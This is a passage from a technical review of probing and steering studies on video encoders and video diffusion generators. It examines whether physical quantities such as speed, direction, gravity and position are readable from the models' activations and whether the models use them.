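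### Readability when almost nothing is left of the video

At −40 dB, a probe on the input does no better than chance on any quantity, but probes on the activations of Wan and CogVideoX can already read the speed and direction of a rolling ball precisely. Kneifl and colleagues take this as evidence that generators construct physical representations instead of inheriting them from the input.

The result is surprising enough to check whether the input contains enough information. A single frame doesn't reveal speed, so that information has to come from the noised latent, where the signal is a hundredth as strong as the noise. A network can improve this ratio by adding up many numbers, because adding $N$ of them increases a consistent signal $N$ times but random noise only $\sqrt{N}$ times. In Wan, the ball covers roughly 7 to 14 tokens at each time step. Each token holds 64 latent numbers, so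 there are about 9,000 to 19,000 numbers to combine over the 21 time steps. Combining them improves the ratio 100 to 140 times.

Even a detector that knew the ball's appearance and exact path would then have a signal only about as strong as the noise. Wan can get the appearance from the first frame, but it has to find the path. The estimate is rough, and a ball that contrasts strongly with the floor would be easier to detect. Still, by this estimate, a precise reading of speed is near the limit of what the input allows.

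The object-region readout could itself supply some of the missing information, because it follows the ball's true position. The region stays near the starting point if the ball is slow and moves away quickly if it is fast. So even if the activations encoded only each token's distance from the ball's position in the first frame, their average over the region would reveal the ball's speed without the model having computed any motion.

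Open-Sora provides some evidence against this explanation. It also receives the first frame, and the readout follows the ball in the same way, but Open-Sora's scores only start to rise near the middle of the denoising process. A pooled readout at −40 dB would be a better test because it doesn't use the ball's position. At 0 dB, a pooled readout supports Kneifl and colleagues, with an R² of 0.78 for speed in Wan, 0.53 higher than the R² for the input. The claim that the transformer makes motion more readable is well supported at moderate noise and less certain at extreme noise.

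### Why depth matters less than in encoders

In V-JEPA 2, motion direction became reliably readable about a third of the way through the network. In the three generators, Kneifl and colleagues found that the physical quantities become readable within the first few blocks, peak in the early to middle part of the network and remain readable up to the output, with no comparable rise partway through. The noise level affects the scores more than depth does. Wan and CogVideoX score best while the input is still very noisy, and Open-Sora scores best when it is much cleaner.

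A sharp rise could still occur early in the network. The sampled blocks in Wan are about four apart, so a jump between the first and the fourth would be easy to miss. An early rise would also be plausible because the latent already contains some information about motion, while V-JEPA 2 starts from raw colour values. The generators and encoders were also tested with different readouts and different clips, which lasted more than three seconds for the generators and two thirds of a second for the encoders. Probing V-JEPA 2 on the Genesis clips with the same object-region readout would remove these differences.

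How well plausibility can be read from activations depends more on depth than on noise level, even in generators. Esmati and colleagues found the best blocks between about 60% and 75% of the way through their three models, with little change over most noise levels. Punzo and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LTX-Video at four depths and ten noise levels. The best score came halfway through the network in all six combinations of benchmark and probe, while the best noise level ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 with no clear pattern.

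Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026), in *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, added noise to about 4,500 AI-generated videos that people had rated for physical common sense. In CogVideoX-2B, their probe did best at block 10 of 30, while Esmati and colleagues had found block 21 best in the same model. At block 10, the probe ranked a random plausible video above a random implausible one 61% of the time at the lowest of three noise levels and 64% at the highest. The signal is weak, but it doesn't fade as noise increases within that range.

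The flat depth profile therefore seems to apply to simple physical quantities and not to everything a generator represents about physics. Judging plausibility may take more computation than measuring motion. But the plausibility probes mostly used averages over the whole frame, so part of the difference could come from the readout.

### When generation settles the motion

If motion is readable at high noise, a generator should determine it early when it produces a new video. *DreamTraj* (2026) tests this along the model's own sampling path, without adding noise or running the process backward. It reads an object's motion from Wan 2.2, the successor to Wan 2.1, by using the network's attention to match the object's patches across frames. The motion signal stops improving at step 16 of 40, where the noise weight is about 0.88, or roughly −17 dB. This agrees well with the early peak that Kneifl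 and colleagues found in Wan 2.1.

In *TARS* (2026), when the model received a source video only during the high-noise steps, the output kept the source's layout and human motion, but the people's identity drifted. Appearance took shape in later steps. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) places motion planning in the first 10% of the steps. Its fine-tuning experiments changed how a generator encodes position. Objects' paths became distorted when half or fewer of the training samples came from those early steps, and the videos looked worse when too few came from later steps.

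The training task may explain this order. *Video Diffusion Models Excel at Tracking Similar-Looking Objects Without Supervision* (2025) argues that strong noise hides fine detail, so the network can reduce its error only by using coarse signals such as changes in an object's position. Its tracking experiments found useful motion information even in very noisy inputs.

*Causality in Video Diffusers is Separable from Denoising* (2026) found that blocks 10 to 25 of the generator it studied repeatedly computed nearly the same features over 50 denoising steps. After fine-tuning, the model could run in full for only the first five steps and skip the middle blocks afterwards. This is compatible with the large effect of noise in the probing results, because activations can change quickly during a few very noisy steps and then stay nearly constant for the rest of the run. Open-Sora's late rise fits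 less well. Recording its activations during its own sampling would show whether it also determines motion later than Wan does.

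## Where in the frame the information sits, and whether it carries over to new scenes

An object's position differs from its speed or direction because the token grid already supplies most of it. A token in the third column of V-JEPA 2's grid starts out with the third strip of the picture, so a network that marks which tokens contain the ball has almost located it. If a ball is equally likely to be anywhere across the frame, knowing only which of $n$ equal columns it is in gives an R² for horizontal position of

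$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}.$$

For the 14 columns of V-JEPA 2 that is 0.995. A high position score is therefore weak evidence that a network represents physics.

Whether a probe can recover an object's position depends on the readout. Suppose that five tokens each hold two numbers, a marker that is 1 if the ball is there and 0 otherwise, and the token's column number, from 1 to 5. The average marker is 0.2 and the average column number is 3 wherever the ball is, so a pooled probe, which receives only these averages, cannot find it. If a layer first multiplies the two numbers within each token, the average of the products is the ball's column divided by five, and a linear probe can read it. An object-region readout averages the column numbers of only the tokens on the ball, so it gives the right answer even if the network never detected a ball, because the researcher used the true position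 to choose the tokens.

The example assumes that tokens encode their own position. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) tested this in image transformers in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*. Older designs add a learned vector for each position at the input, and in one such model a linear probe identified a token's exact position among 196 with 99.7% accuracy. Newer designs, including V-JEPA 2, use rotary encoding, which rotates the vectors that attention compares, by angles that depend on row and column, and adds nothing to the tokens themselves. Attention then has access only to the offsets between tokens, so the model needs a reference point to determine absolute position, and it seems to use the edge of the image. At block 4 of the rotary models, probes for row and column were 95–100% accurate on border patches and 14–56% accurate on interior patches, compared with 7% for guessing.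 Video encoders may differ, but the result is a reason not to assume that every token encodes its position equally clearly.

### Position in game simulators and in 3D

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, decoded positions from two networks that learn to simulate Atari games, predicting the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND is a diffusion model that squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. The best linear probes for Breakout gave these R² values:

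| Quantity | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle, horizontal | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle scores aren't evidence about the networks, since raw pixels do equally well. The ball does test the networks, and its scores are moderate. The tokens form a four-by-four grid, so the ball's column alone would give a score of about 0.94 if the ball spent equal time everywhere. The transformer contributes little, since the part of IRIS that turns frames into tokens already reaches 0.83 for horizontal position. In Pong, which has no bricks, both networks reach 0.97 or more.

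Zhang's other experiments address whether the networks use this information. Pushing IRIS's activations further along a probe axis changed its predictions more, but a larger push along almost any axis would do that, and Zhang reports no comparison with random axes. Zhang also replaced the tokens one at a time to measure each one's importance. In Breakout, the most important token covered the score and part of the bricks, and a token's importance was only moderately related to the ball's location. In Pong, the two were almost unrelated.

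Position is also easier to read than velocity in small models built for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reproduces one of these models, LeWorldModel, on a task in which an agent moves between two rooms, and a linear probe recovers the agent's position with a score of about 0.997. The original paper, *LeWorldModel* (2026), also reports probe results for a comparison model, PLDM, on a simulated robot arm. A linear probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.985 with the true position of a block, but only 0.115 with the true velocity of the arm's joints. A small neural network raises the velocity correlation only to 0.536. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider likewise found inaccurate velocity to be a recurring failure of control models trained from pixels.

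A location in three-dimensional space is harder to recover, because the grid only gives a place in the picture. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, trained a probe to predict three things from four frames of a clip: the 3D coordinates of every visible point, measured from the first camera position, the depth of each point, and the camera's movement. They included DINOv2, an image encoder that processes each frame alone, and Fast3R, which its developers trained on 3D data. On a set of large, cluttered scenes the errors, in relative units, were:

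| Model | Kind | Error in 3D points | Error in depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | image encoder | 2.81 | 0.53 |
| V-JEPA | video encoder | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| CogVideoX | generator | 1.75 | 0.61 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | generator | 1.31 | 0.45 |
| Wan 2.1 (14B) | generator | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| Fast3R | trained on 3D data | 1.38 | 0.51 |

DINOv2 does about as well as V-JEPA on depth, which can largely be estimated from one frame, but much worse on points, which require a common coordinate system for all the frames. So the video models combine information across frames. Wan's features also support better 3D estimates here than those of a network trained for 3D estimation.

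The probe in this study is a four-layer transformer, which can compute a good deal of geometry itself. The scores therefore show that the features contain the information, but not that it is linearly decodable. The comparison with DINOv2 partly controls for the probe's own contribution, since it uses the same probe. The supplement to *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* also reports the same ranking on 3D points for a probe half as wide. The videos mostly show static scenes filmed by a moving camera, so the results concern layout and viewpoint more than moving objects.

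### Objects out of sight

A hidden object occupies no visible token, so the token grid doesn't show where it is. In *Flow Equivariant World Models*, for example, the probes have to predict a block's position relative to the viewer even when the block is outside the view.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2 on rendered scenes in which a ball disappears from view. They hid the ball's path from the encoder, had the predictor fill in the missing features, and checked whether the result was closer to a version of the scene with the ball or one without it. For a moving ball, the Huge model's prediction was closer to the version with the ball in 92% of scenes at the first time step and in none at the next, about a quarter of a second later. Results were better for a stationary ball, averaging 41%.

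The encoder did much better than the predictor in a test where a box closes over the ball. For 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a linear probe on the encoder's features could tell with 91–100% accuracy whether it contained a ball. The same probe found the ball in only 2% of the predictor's outputs once the box had been closed for half a second. The comparison is a little unequal because the encoder's attention spans the whole clip, so tokens on the closed box can draw directly on frames where the ball was visible. But the predictor also has access to those frames, and it mostly fails to carry the information about the hidden ball forward, at least in these scenes.

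### Direction signals spread across the encoder's patches

A probe can also predict motion direction from position alone. Kim and colleagues fitted linear probes for motion direction and got 98.8% accuracy from V-JEPA 2.1 Large and 97.4% from SigLIP, which processes every frame separately. They point out that the object's position at the first time step is enough to solve their task. High accuracy on those clips is therefore almost no evidence that a model encodes motion.

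The shortcut that complicates the tuning curves also complicates probes on single patches in the Kubric clips. Even if a patch near one edge encodes only that a ball is present, that signal partly indicates the ball's direction, and the same signal at the opposite edge indicates the opposite direction.

Joseph and colleagues find that direction signals in the early layers of V-JEPA 2 Large depend on the patch, and that no single patch has enough information to give a reliable answer. That changes abruptly between layers 7 and 8, although single patches are still less accurate than the average over all patches. In the baseline for a later experiment, R² is 0.72 for single patches and 0.97 for the average.

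A further test addresses the shortcut. Joseph and colleagues fitted a direction probe on patches from one half of the frame and scored it on the other half. It transferred poorly in early layers and much better after the transition. To see what that requires, write the activations of the token at place $p$ as

$$h_p(\theta) = m_p + u_p\cos\theta + v_p\sin\theta .$$

A probe fitted in one place works in another only if the vectors $u_p$ and $v_p$, along which direction changes the activations, are similar in both places. A code based on where the ball appears would not transfer, because its meaning reverses from one side of the frame to the other. Successful transfer in the later layers is therefore better evidence of a real direction signal than the single-patch scores are.

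The early failure is harder to interpret because the average activation $m_p$ may also differ between the halves. That difference would add a constant error to every prediction and could make the R² low even if $u_p$ and $v_p$ were identical. Correcting for the constant would show whether early layers use different axes in different places or only have different average activations.

Joseph and colleagues count the spread of direction information over patches as evidence against object slots, which are separate stores for each object's state. But with only one ball in the clip, the network doesn't need to keep the ball's direction in one place to avoid confusing it with another's. A proper test would use two balls rolling in different directions, and check whether the tokens on each ball encode that ball's direction and what can be read from the tokens far from both.

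### Information at the object in generators

Kneifl and colleagues looked at tokens on and off the object in the three generators. Their object region covers 1–2% of all tokens, or roughly 16 to 31 of the 1,560 tokens at each time step in Wan 2.1. The table compares R² for the pooled readout and the object region at equal signal and noise.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1, pooled / object | CogVideoX-1.5, pooled / object | Open-Sora 2.0, pooled / object |
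|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of gravity | 0.13 / 0.92 | 0.23 / 0.90 | 0.17 / 0.61 |
| Launch angle | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.83 |
| Speed, rolling | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.74 / 0.98 | 0.64 / 0.91 |
| Motion direction, x component | 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.53 / 0.87 |
| Ball radius, rolling | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Total momentum | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.64 / 0.58 |

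Gravity can barely be read from the average over the whole frame, as expected if the ball's tokens hold it and the other 98% add unrelated variation. Radius can still be read from that average because a bigger ball fills more of the frame. Even the input to Wan's transformer gives 0.94 for radius when averaged over the whole frame. Averaged over the object region, the input gives only 0.31, because the region grows with the ball and so hides its size.

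Total momentum is the exception, with the pooled readout ahead in all three models. This may be because of how the readouts weight the two balls. A ball with twice the radius of the other has eight times the mass and covers four times the area. The pooled readout averages over the whole frame, so it gives the larger ball about four times the weight, while the object-region readout averages the two balls' regions. The pooled readout is therefore closer to weighting the balls by mass, as total momentum does.

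Within the object, the information isn't concentrated in one token. Averaged over four quantities, the token nearest the centre scored 0.04 to 0.09 lower than the whole region. Widening the region from 1 to 1.5 times the ball's radius made little difference, but the score for speed fell when the region was widened further.

#### Mirrored decoys

An object region that follows the ball can leak the ball's path, as the position example showed. In the rolling clips, the balls start within 10 centimetres of the centre on each axis and travel up to 40 centimetres, so a ball's average position depends heavily on its direction. If start position and direction are independent, average position alone would predict about 65% of the variance in each component of direction.

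Kneifl and colleagues controlled for this with decoys, regions of the same size on the opposite side of the frame. The tracked decoy moves as a mirror image of the ball, so it contains no ball, but its position reveals as much about the ball's path. The pinned decoy stays at the mirror image of the ball's starting point, so its position contains no information about later motion. They ran the comparison at a middle layer, with equal signal and noise.

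The tracked decoy kept part of the score for direction, so the choice of region does leak some information, but it scored clearly lower than the region on the ball. Scores dropped sharply with the pinned decoy, most of all in CogVideoX. Together, these results are good evidence that the ball's own tokens hold more information about its motion than distant tokens do. Running the tracked decoy at −40 dB would also help test whether the path of the region partly explains the surprisingly high speed scores there.

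#### Before and after a collision

Balls in the collision clips have one speed before contact and another after it. Kneifl and colleagues used these clips to test whether the tokens at each time step hold the speed at that moment or a summary of the whole clip. For each of the two speeds, they fitted one probe on time steps from the phase when the ball had that speed and another on time steps from the other phase.

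The same phase always gave the better score. The other phase still retained a good deal, here as a share of the same-phase score:

| Readout | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later speed, from time steps before contact | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| Earlier speed, from time steps after contact | 67% | 51% | 10% |

The two speeds have a correlation of only 0.22, so either speed would explain only about 5% of the variance in the other. The tokens before contact must therefore contain information about the later speed beyond what the earlier speed provides.

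The earlier tokens can hold information about the later speed without the model predicting it, though Kneifl and colleagues call this anticipation. The model receives the whole noisy clip at once, so attention can copy the speed back from later frames. Testing for prediction would require removing the frames after contact from the input. The physics also doesn't explain why the earlier tokens hold more information about the phase after contact than the later tokens hold about the phase before it. An elastic collision is reversible, so one can calculate the velocities on either side of the contact from the masses and the full velocities on the other side.

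#### Gravity from one time step

If a token at one moment holds the strength of gravity, the model must have brought that information from other moments, because the ball's path barely curves in the time one token covers. A latent frame in Wan covers four video frames, an eighth of a second from first to last. Over that time, gravity of 0.2 m/s² bends the path away from a straight line by about 0.4 millimetres, for a ball 16 to 24 centimetres across. CogVideoX pairs its latent frames, which raises the deviation to about 2 millimetres.

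The probes also recovered little from the input. On the object region at a single time step, R² for gravity was at chance for the pixels, 0.07 to 0.12 for the clean latent, and 0.41 to 0.81 for the transformer's activations. Kneifl and colleagues conclude that the generators compute quantities like gravity globally and store them locally.

The argument has a gap because it assumes that one position contains no information about acceleration, which is true for a single ball but not across this set of clips. All the balls start at nearly the same height, and stronger gravity leaves them lower. Given the ranges of launch speed and gravity, the ball's height would predict about a fifth of the variance in gravity halfway through the clip and about half at the end. The pixel baseline discards height by averaging over the object region, whereas the transformer's tokens may encode their position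 in the frame. The highest scores are well above what height could explain, but the lowest might not be, depending on the time step. Adding the ball's true position to the baseline would show whether height explains them.

### Are the two patterns comparable?

In V-JEPA 2, information about direction is spread over many patches, while in the generators most of what a probe can read is in the ball's tokens. The difference may be real, because V-JEPA 2 learns to predict the features of hidden patches from whichever patches remain, and this could reward having the same information in many places. A generator has to produce the right content at each place, and the content of a patch of bare floor doesn't depend much on the speed of a ball elsewhere.

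But the experiments don't establish a difference, because they measured different things. Joseph and colleagues tested direction at fixed places and did not compare regions on and off the ball. Kneifl and colleagues followed the ball and did not test whether single background tokens could be read. The results also overlap somewhat. Wan's pooled readout reaches 0.85 for direction, and a signal in V-JEPA 2 can be present all over the frame and still be strongest at the ball. Applying the object region and both decoys to V-JEPA 2's grid, on the same clips, would test for a difference directly.

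### Transfer to new scenes

A probe that scores well on clips from one scene may depend on features of that scene. Kneifl and colleagues tested this by fitting object-region probes on one kind of clip and scoring them on another that differed in one way. In the rolling clips, they replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a drinks can, or the overhead camera with an oblique side view. In the collision clips, they increased the number of balls from two to five.

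When the probes are applied unchanged to new scenes, they appear to fail if judged by R², but their predictions usually still correlate strongly with the true values. Across 57 combinations of model, quantity and change of scene, the median R² was 0.16, with 26 values below zero, while the median correlation was 0.896.

#### How R² and correlation can disagree

Take three balls with speeds of 1, 3 and 5 and a probe that predicts 5, 7 and 9. The order and the spacing are perfect, so the correlation is 1. Every prediction is 4 too high, however, which gives a squared error of 48 against 8 for guessing the mean, and an R² of −5. In general,

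$$R^2 = 2rs - s^2 - b^2,$$

where $r$ is the correlation, $s$ the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the true values, and $b$ the average error, measured in standard deviations of the true values. With $r = 0.9$, a suitable spread and no average error, R² is 0.81. An average error of one standard deviation brings it down to −0.19. Correlation ignores both $s$ and $b$.

A new scene can easily produce such an error. If a different floor adds the same vector $\delta$ to the activations in every clip, it adds the same number, $w \cdot \delta$, to every prediction. Wan's speed probe on the rolling can had a correlation of 0.97 and an R² of −2.27. The clips' speeds range from 3 to 12 centimetres per second, so a constant error of about 5 centimetres per second would be enough to produce that R².

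Kneifl and colleagues therefore rescaled the output of each probe, leaving its weights alone:

$$\hat q = a\,(w \cdot h) + b_0 .$$

The gain $a$ and the offset $b_0$ were fitted on ten labelled clips from the new scene. Even the best values of $a$ and $b_0$ can't raise R² above $r^2$, so fitting them can't make a probe work if its axis carries no information about the new clips.

#### What transferred

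Each cell gives the median R² over the quantities tested, first unchanged and then rescaled.

| What changed | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.58 / 0.88 | 0.55 / 0.89 | −30.70 / 0.03 |
| Object shape | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.40 / 0.93 | −14.13 / 0.65 |
| Viewpoint | 0.05 / 0.54 | −0.38 / 0.45 | −29.19 / 0.05 |
| Number of balls | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.95 | −0.57 / 0.32 |

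For Wan and CogVideoX, the axes that carry speed and direction hardly depend on the floor, the shape of the object or the number of balls. Going from two balls to five needs almost no rescaling, which fits with the information being stored at each object. Open-Sora also carries speed information in the checkerboard clips, where a newly fitted probe reads it with an R² of 0.93, but the information lies along a different axis from the one that worked on the wooden floor.

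Pooled probes transferred only to the new shape, where the rescaled median across the three models was 0.77. The median was 0.10 for a new viewpoint and close to zero for a new background and for more balls. Changing the floor disrupts transfer because it alters nearly all the tokens in a pooled average, whereas swapping a ball for a can alters very few. Transfer to five balls failed because pooled probes couldn't read an individual ball's speed or direction in those clips, even when fitted on them.

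The viewpoint test is the most informative of the four. Under an overhead camera, speed across the floor and speed across the picture are nearly the same. From the side, a ball's speed across the picture also depends on its distance and heading. Wan's speed probe scored 0.54 from the side view after rescaling, compared with 0.91 for a probe fitted on that view. This is roughly what one might see if the probe reads motion in the picture rather than in the scene, although the drop alone doesn't prove it. Direction along one axis held up better, at 0.91 in both Wan and CogVideoX. Fitting one probe on many viewpoints at once would show whether the activations contain an axis for speed across the floor that works from any angle.

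All of these scenes come from the same simulator, with one change at a time and a known object position. Real video offers none of that. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026), in *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, used recordings of people opening drawers and doors with a gripper that measures force, and tested their probes in rooms that the probes had not been fitted on. To avoid having to know where the contact is, they scored every token with the same weights and kept the highest score at each time step:

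$$\hat u_t = \max_k \,(w \cdot z_{t,k} + b),$$

where $z_{t,k}$ is token $k$ at time step $t$. Force is a harder target than speed, because two doors can move alike and need different amounts of it.

With the camera on the gripper, the force predicted from V-JEPA 2.1's activations had an average correlation of 0.53 with the measured force and an R² of 0.17. The figures were 0.48 and −0.01 for VideoMAE-v2, and 0.35 and −0.06 for the 14-billion-parameter Wan. The gap between correlation and R² resembles the one in the simulated scenes, but here correcting every prediction with the same gain and offset might not close it. Tristram and colleagues calculated the correlation within each contact and then averaged, but calculated R² over all contacts together. A probe can therefore follow the rise and fall of force during each pull and still be wrong by a different amount for every door.

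## Whether the models use what can be read from them

A probe is not part of the network, and the researcher chooses its weights. The network's later layers have their own weights, which may ignore the axis that the probe reads. Suppose a layer holds a ball's speed $s$ in two activations, $x_1 = s$ and $x_2 = s$, and the next layer calculates its output from $x_1$ alone. A probe can read speed perfectly from either activation, but setting $x_1$ to zero changes the output and setting $x_2$ to zero does not.

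An intervention can test whether a model uses the information that can be read from its activations. The researcher changes the activations at one layer during a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the result with an undisturbed run. Any large enough change will disturb a network, so the researcher also needs a control change of the same size. Zhang pushed activations along probe axes in game simulators but did not include this control.

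If altering activations changes the model's predictions or the video it generates, later computation depends on those activations. But if only another probe's reading changes, the two probes may just have similar weights. Most interventions on video encoders have measured probe readings.

### Readable variables that a model ignores

The clearest cases come from video language models, in which a small connecting network passes a video encoder's output to a language model that answers questions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Which Way Did It Move?*, showed one such model, LLaVA-Video-7B, clips of a single shape moving left, right, up or down. A linear probe identified the direction 99.8% of the time from the encoder's output, 96.5% of the time after the connecting network, and about 95% of the time from the token the language model uses to produce its answer. But the model itself answered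 correctly only 27.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Fine-tuning on 100,000 synthetic clips raised the model's accuracy to 99.7% on simple shapes. On cut-out photographs of objects moving over real backgrounds, its answers were still 12.1 points less accurate than the probe's. The activations differed between directions in the same way as for simple shapes, but the differences were smaller, and Lee and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by scaling up these differences. This suggests that a model may sometimes fail to use a readable variable because the signal is too weak for its later layers, whose weights are fixed. A researcher can still read the variable by fitting a probe's weights to the weak signal.

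Kim and colleagues found a similar gap for speed in a language model attached to V-JEPA 2.1. On 540 questions with three possible answers, a probe was right 86.7% of the time on the encoder's features and 83.5% of the time on the connecting network's output. The language model scored 33.7%, about chance, and gave the same answer to a clip and a re-timed version of it 89% of the time. They then trained the same kind of model with additional clips, reversed, mirrored or re-timed so that the correct answer depended on the change. With the encoder still frozen, accuracy on the speed questions rose to 92.8%.

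Removing eight axes for speed from every visual token lowered the retrained model's accuracy on unseen speed combinations from 98.9% to 65.7%. Removing a random subspace that made up an equally large part of the activations lowered it only to 97.2%. So the model uses these axes for its answers. It must also have other sources of information about speed, because 65.7% is still far above chance and removing the axes lowered accuracy on unseen speed ratios only from 98.7% to 91.5%.

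In both studies, the developers attached the language model to a separately trained encoder. V-JEPA 2's own predictor was trained together with its encoder, so it might use speed and direction even where a language model does not. The results show that a probe can score near 100% on information that the language model does not use at all, but they do not establish that the same happens inside V-JEPA 2.

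### Blocking nearby attention in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues looked for a computation that motion direction and plausibility judgments share. They measured the distance between the tokens that each attention head connects. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer. About a third of the way into V-JEPA 2 Large, heads with an unusually short reach appear alongside long-range ones. To test whether short-range attention matters, they set the attention between nearby tokens to zero in these layers and rescaled the remaining weights.

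"Nearby" can mean close in space, measured in patches, or close in time, measured in the encoder's eight time steps. The table gives scores for some of the conditions. The share of token pairs that each condition blocks can be calculated from the size of the token grid.

| Attention blocked | Token pairs blocked | Motion direction, R² | IntPhys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0% | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
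| Within 3 patches | 12% | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 47% | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 34% | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 69% | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Within 6 time steps | 97% | 0.80 | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Combined, 3 patches and 1 time step | at most 42% | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

Joseph and colleagues conclude that local attention in these layers is a shared mechanism behind both abilities. Scores for classifying ImageNet photographs support part of this conclusion. They hardly change in most conditions, so attention in these layers clearly matters more for tasks that involve time than for recognising a still image.

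However, blocking the same attention connections affects the two abilities very differently. Blocking attention within seven patches removes more than half of the encoder's advantage over guessing on IntPhys but lowers the direction score by only 0.04. Blocking three time steps brings IntPhys down to about chance and leaves direction at 0.83. In the combined condition, direction collapses while IntPhys stays well above chance. If one mechanism produced both abilities, we would expect them to fail together. The results fit better with two computations that take place in the same layers but depend on different connections.

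Probes on single patches partly favour the shared mechanism. The direction scores in the table come from a pooled readout. For single patches, blocking attention within seven patches lowers R² from 0.72 to 0.30, so nearby attention helps bring direction information to each patch, and plausibility might depend on that local information. But blocking three time steps gives a higher single-patch direction score (0.41) and a lower IntPhys score than blocking within seven patches, so plausibility doesn't simply follow local direction either.

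Direction falls to 0.14 in the combined condition, even though it still scores 0.80 when attention is blocked within six time steps, which leaves far fewer connections because only the first and last time steps remain connected. A lack of information flowing between tokens therefore can't be the whole explanation. The altered attention may have shifted the activations away from the ones the probe normally works on, much as a new floor did for the generators' probes. Fitting a new probe in each condition would show how much direction information was lost.

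All of the scores come from readouts that researchers added, so even with new probes, the experiment would address how the encoder makes direction and plausibility readable, not whether it uses them. Repeating the ablation and measuring the error of V-JEPA 2's own predictor would come closer to testing use.

### Steering motion direction in V-JEPA 2

Joseph and colleagues also tried to replace the motion direction in the activations at layer 8 with one of their choice. Changing the activations along a single probe's axes had little effect on the decoded direction, so they used many probes at once, from the same repeated fitting that had given them their counts of axes. Let $W_k$ contain the weights of probe $k$, with one row for the sine and one for the cosine, and $b_k$ its constants. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the rows of all the probes. For a clip with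 pooled activations $x$ and a target angle $\theta^*$, the procedure is:

1. *Project.* Split the activations into a part along the probe axes, with coordinates $c = V^\top x$, and a remainder, $x_\perp = x - Vc$.
2. *Solve.* Find the coordinates $c^*$ for which all the probes predict the target as closely as possible, so that $W_k V c^* + b_k \approx (\sin\theta^*, \cos\theta^*)$ for every $k$.
3. *Rebuild.* Put the new coordinates together with the old remainder, $x^* = V c^* + x_\perp$.

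The equations of the second step don't depend on the original clip, because the remainder is perpendicular to all the probe weights. If the equations have a single solution, every clip gets the same $c^*$. For example, with one probe whose sine and cosine lie on separate axes, and a target of 90 degrees, clips at (0.7, 0.7) and (−1, 0) would both end up at (1, 0). The procedure overwrites whatever the clip had along these axes (40 axes for 20 probes) with fixed values, rather than rotating each ball's direction and keeping its other properties.

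The probes used for steering will read the target afterwards, because the second step chooses the values that make them do so. This probably explains why Joseph and colleagues report an error below half a degree when they steer along all the axes at layer 8. In a more informative test, they fitted the steering probes on 240 clips and a separate probe on the remaining 103, then steered those 103 clips towards 90 degrees. The average difference between the target and the separate probe's reading fell from 82.9 degrees to 11.9 degrees with 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five.

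This shows that the axes are not just an accident of the clips used to find them, but not that V-JEPA 2 uses them. The separate probe is applied directly to the steered activations, so the test doesn't involve the later layers of V-JEPA 2's encoder or its predictor. Accordingly, in the ICML version, Joseph and colleagues write of changing the "decoded direction".

It is also hard to infer from this test that the encoder needs dozens of axes for direction. The separate probe's reading of a steered clip is

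$$w \cdot x^* + b = w \cdot V c^* + w \cdot x_\perp + b .$$

The first term is the same for every clip, but the second still depends on the original direction if the probe's weights $w$ lie partly outside the steered axes. Adding steering probes covers more of $w$, so the error falls. But with so few clips, two probes will differ substantially even if the underlying code is simple. The test might therefore need many axes for the same reason that the counts of axes came out high.

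The comparison with language models is therefore uneven. Steering a language model along a single axis can be enough to change behaviour such as refusing a request, and researchers judge success by the text the model writes. A comparable test for V-JEPA 2 would run the remaining layers and the predictor on the steered activations. If prediction depends on the encoder's direction code, the predicted features of later frames should resemble those of a ball rolling at 90 degrees.

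### Steering plausibility in VideoMAE

Nahid Alam's *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* has the same limitation. The study fits a linear plausibility probe at layer 5 of the 12-layer VideoMAE, scales its weights to a vector $v$ of length 1, and adds a multiple of this vector to every token:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \alpha v, \qquad v = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

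At a steering strength of $\alpha = 5$, the probe classified all 72 test videos as impossible, and at −5 it classified them all as possible. The flip rates were 25% and 75%, because the probe had already classified about three quarters of the videos as impossible before steering.

A large enough $\alpha$ guarantees a result like this. Adding $\alpha v$ to every token at layer 5 also adds $\alpha v$ to their average, which raises the probe's score by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$ whatever the video shows. The same would happen with a probe for the colour of the floor.

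Alam also added the vector at one layer at a time, with a strength of 10. Adding it at layers 0 to 5 flipped the probe's reading for 25% of the videos, and adding it at layers 6 to 11 flipped none. Any network would show this cut-off, because the probe always read layer 5 and a change at a later layer can't affect an earlier one. Alam, however, interprets the cut-off as evidence that the relevant representation sits in layers 0 to 5.

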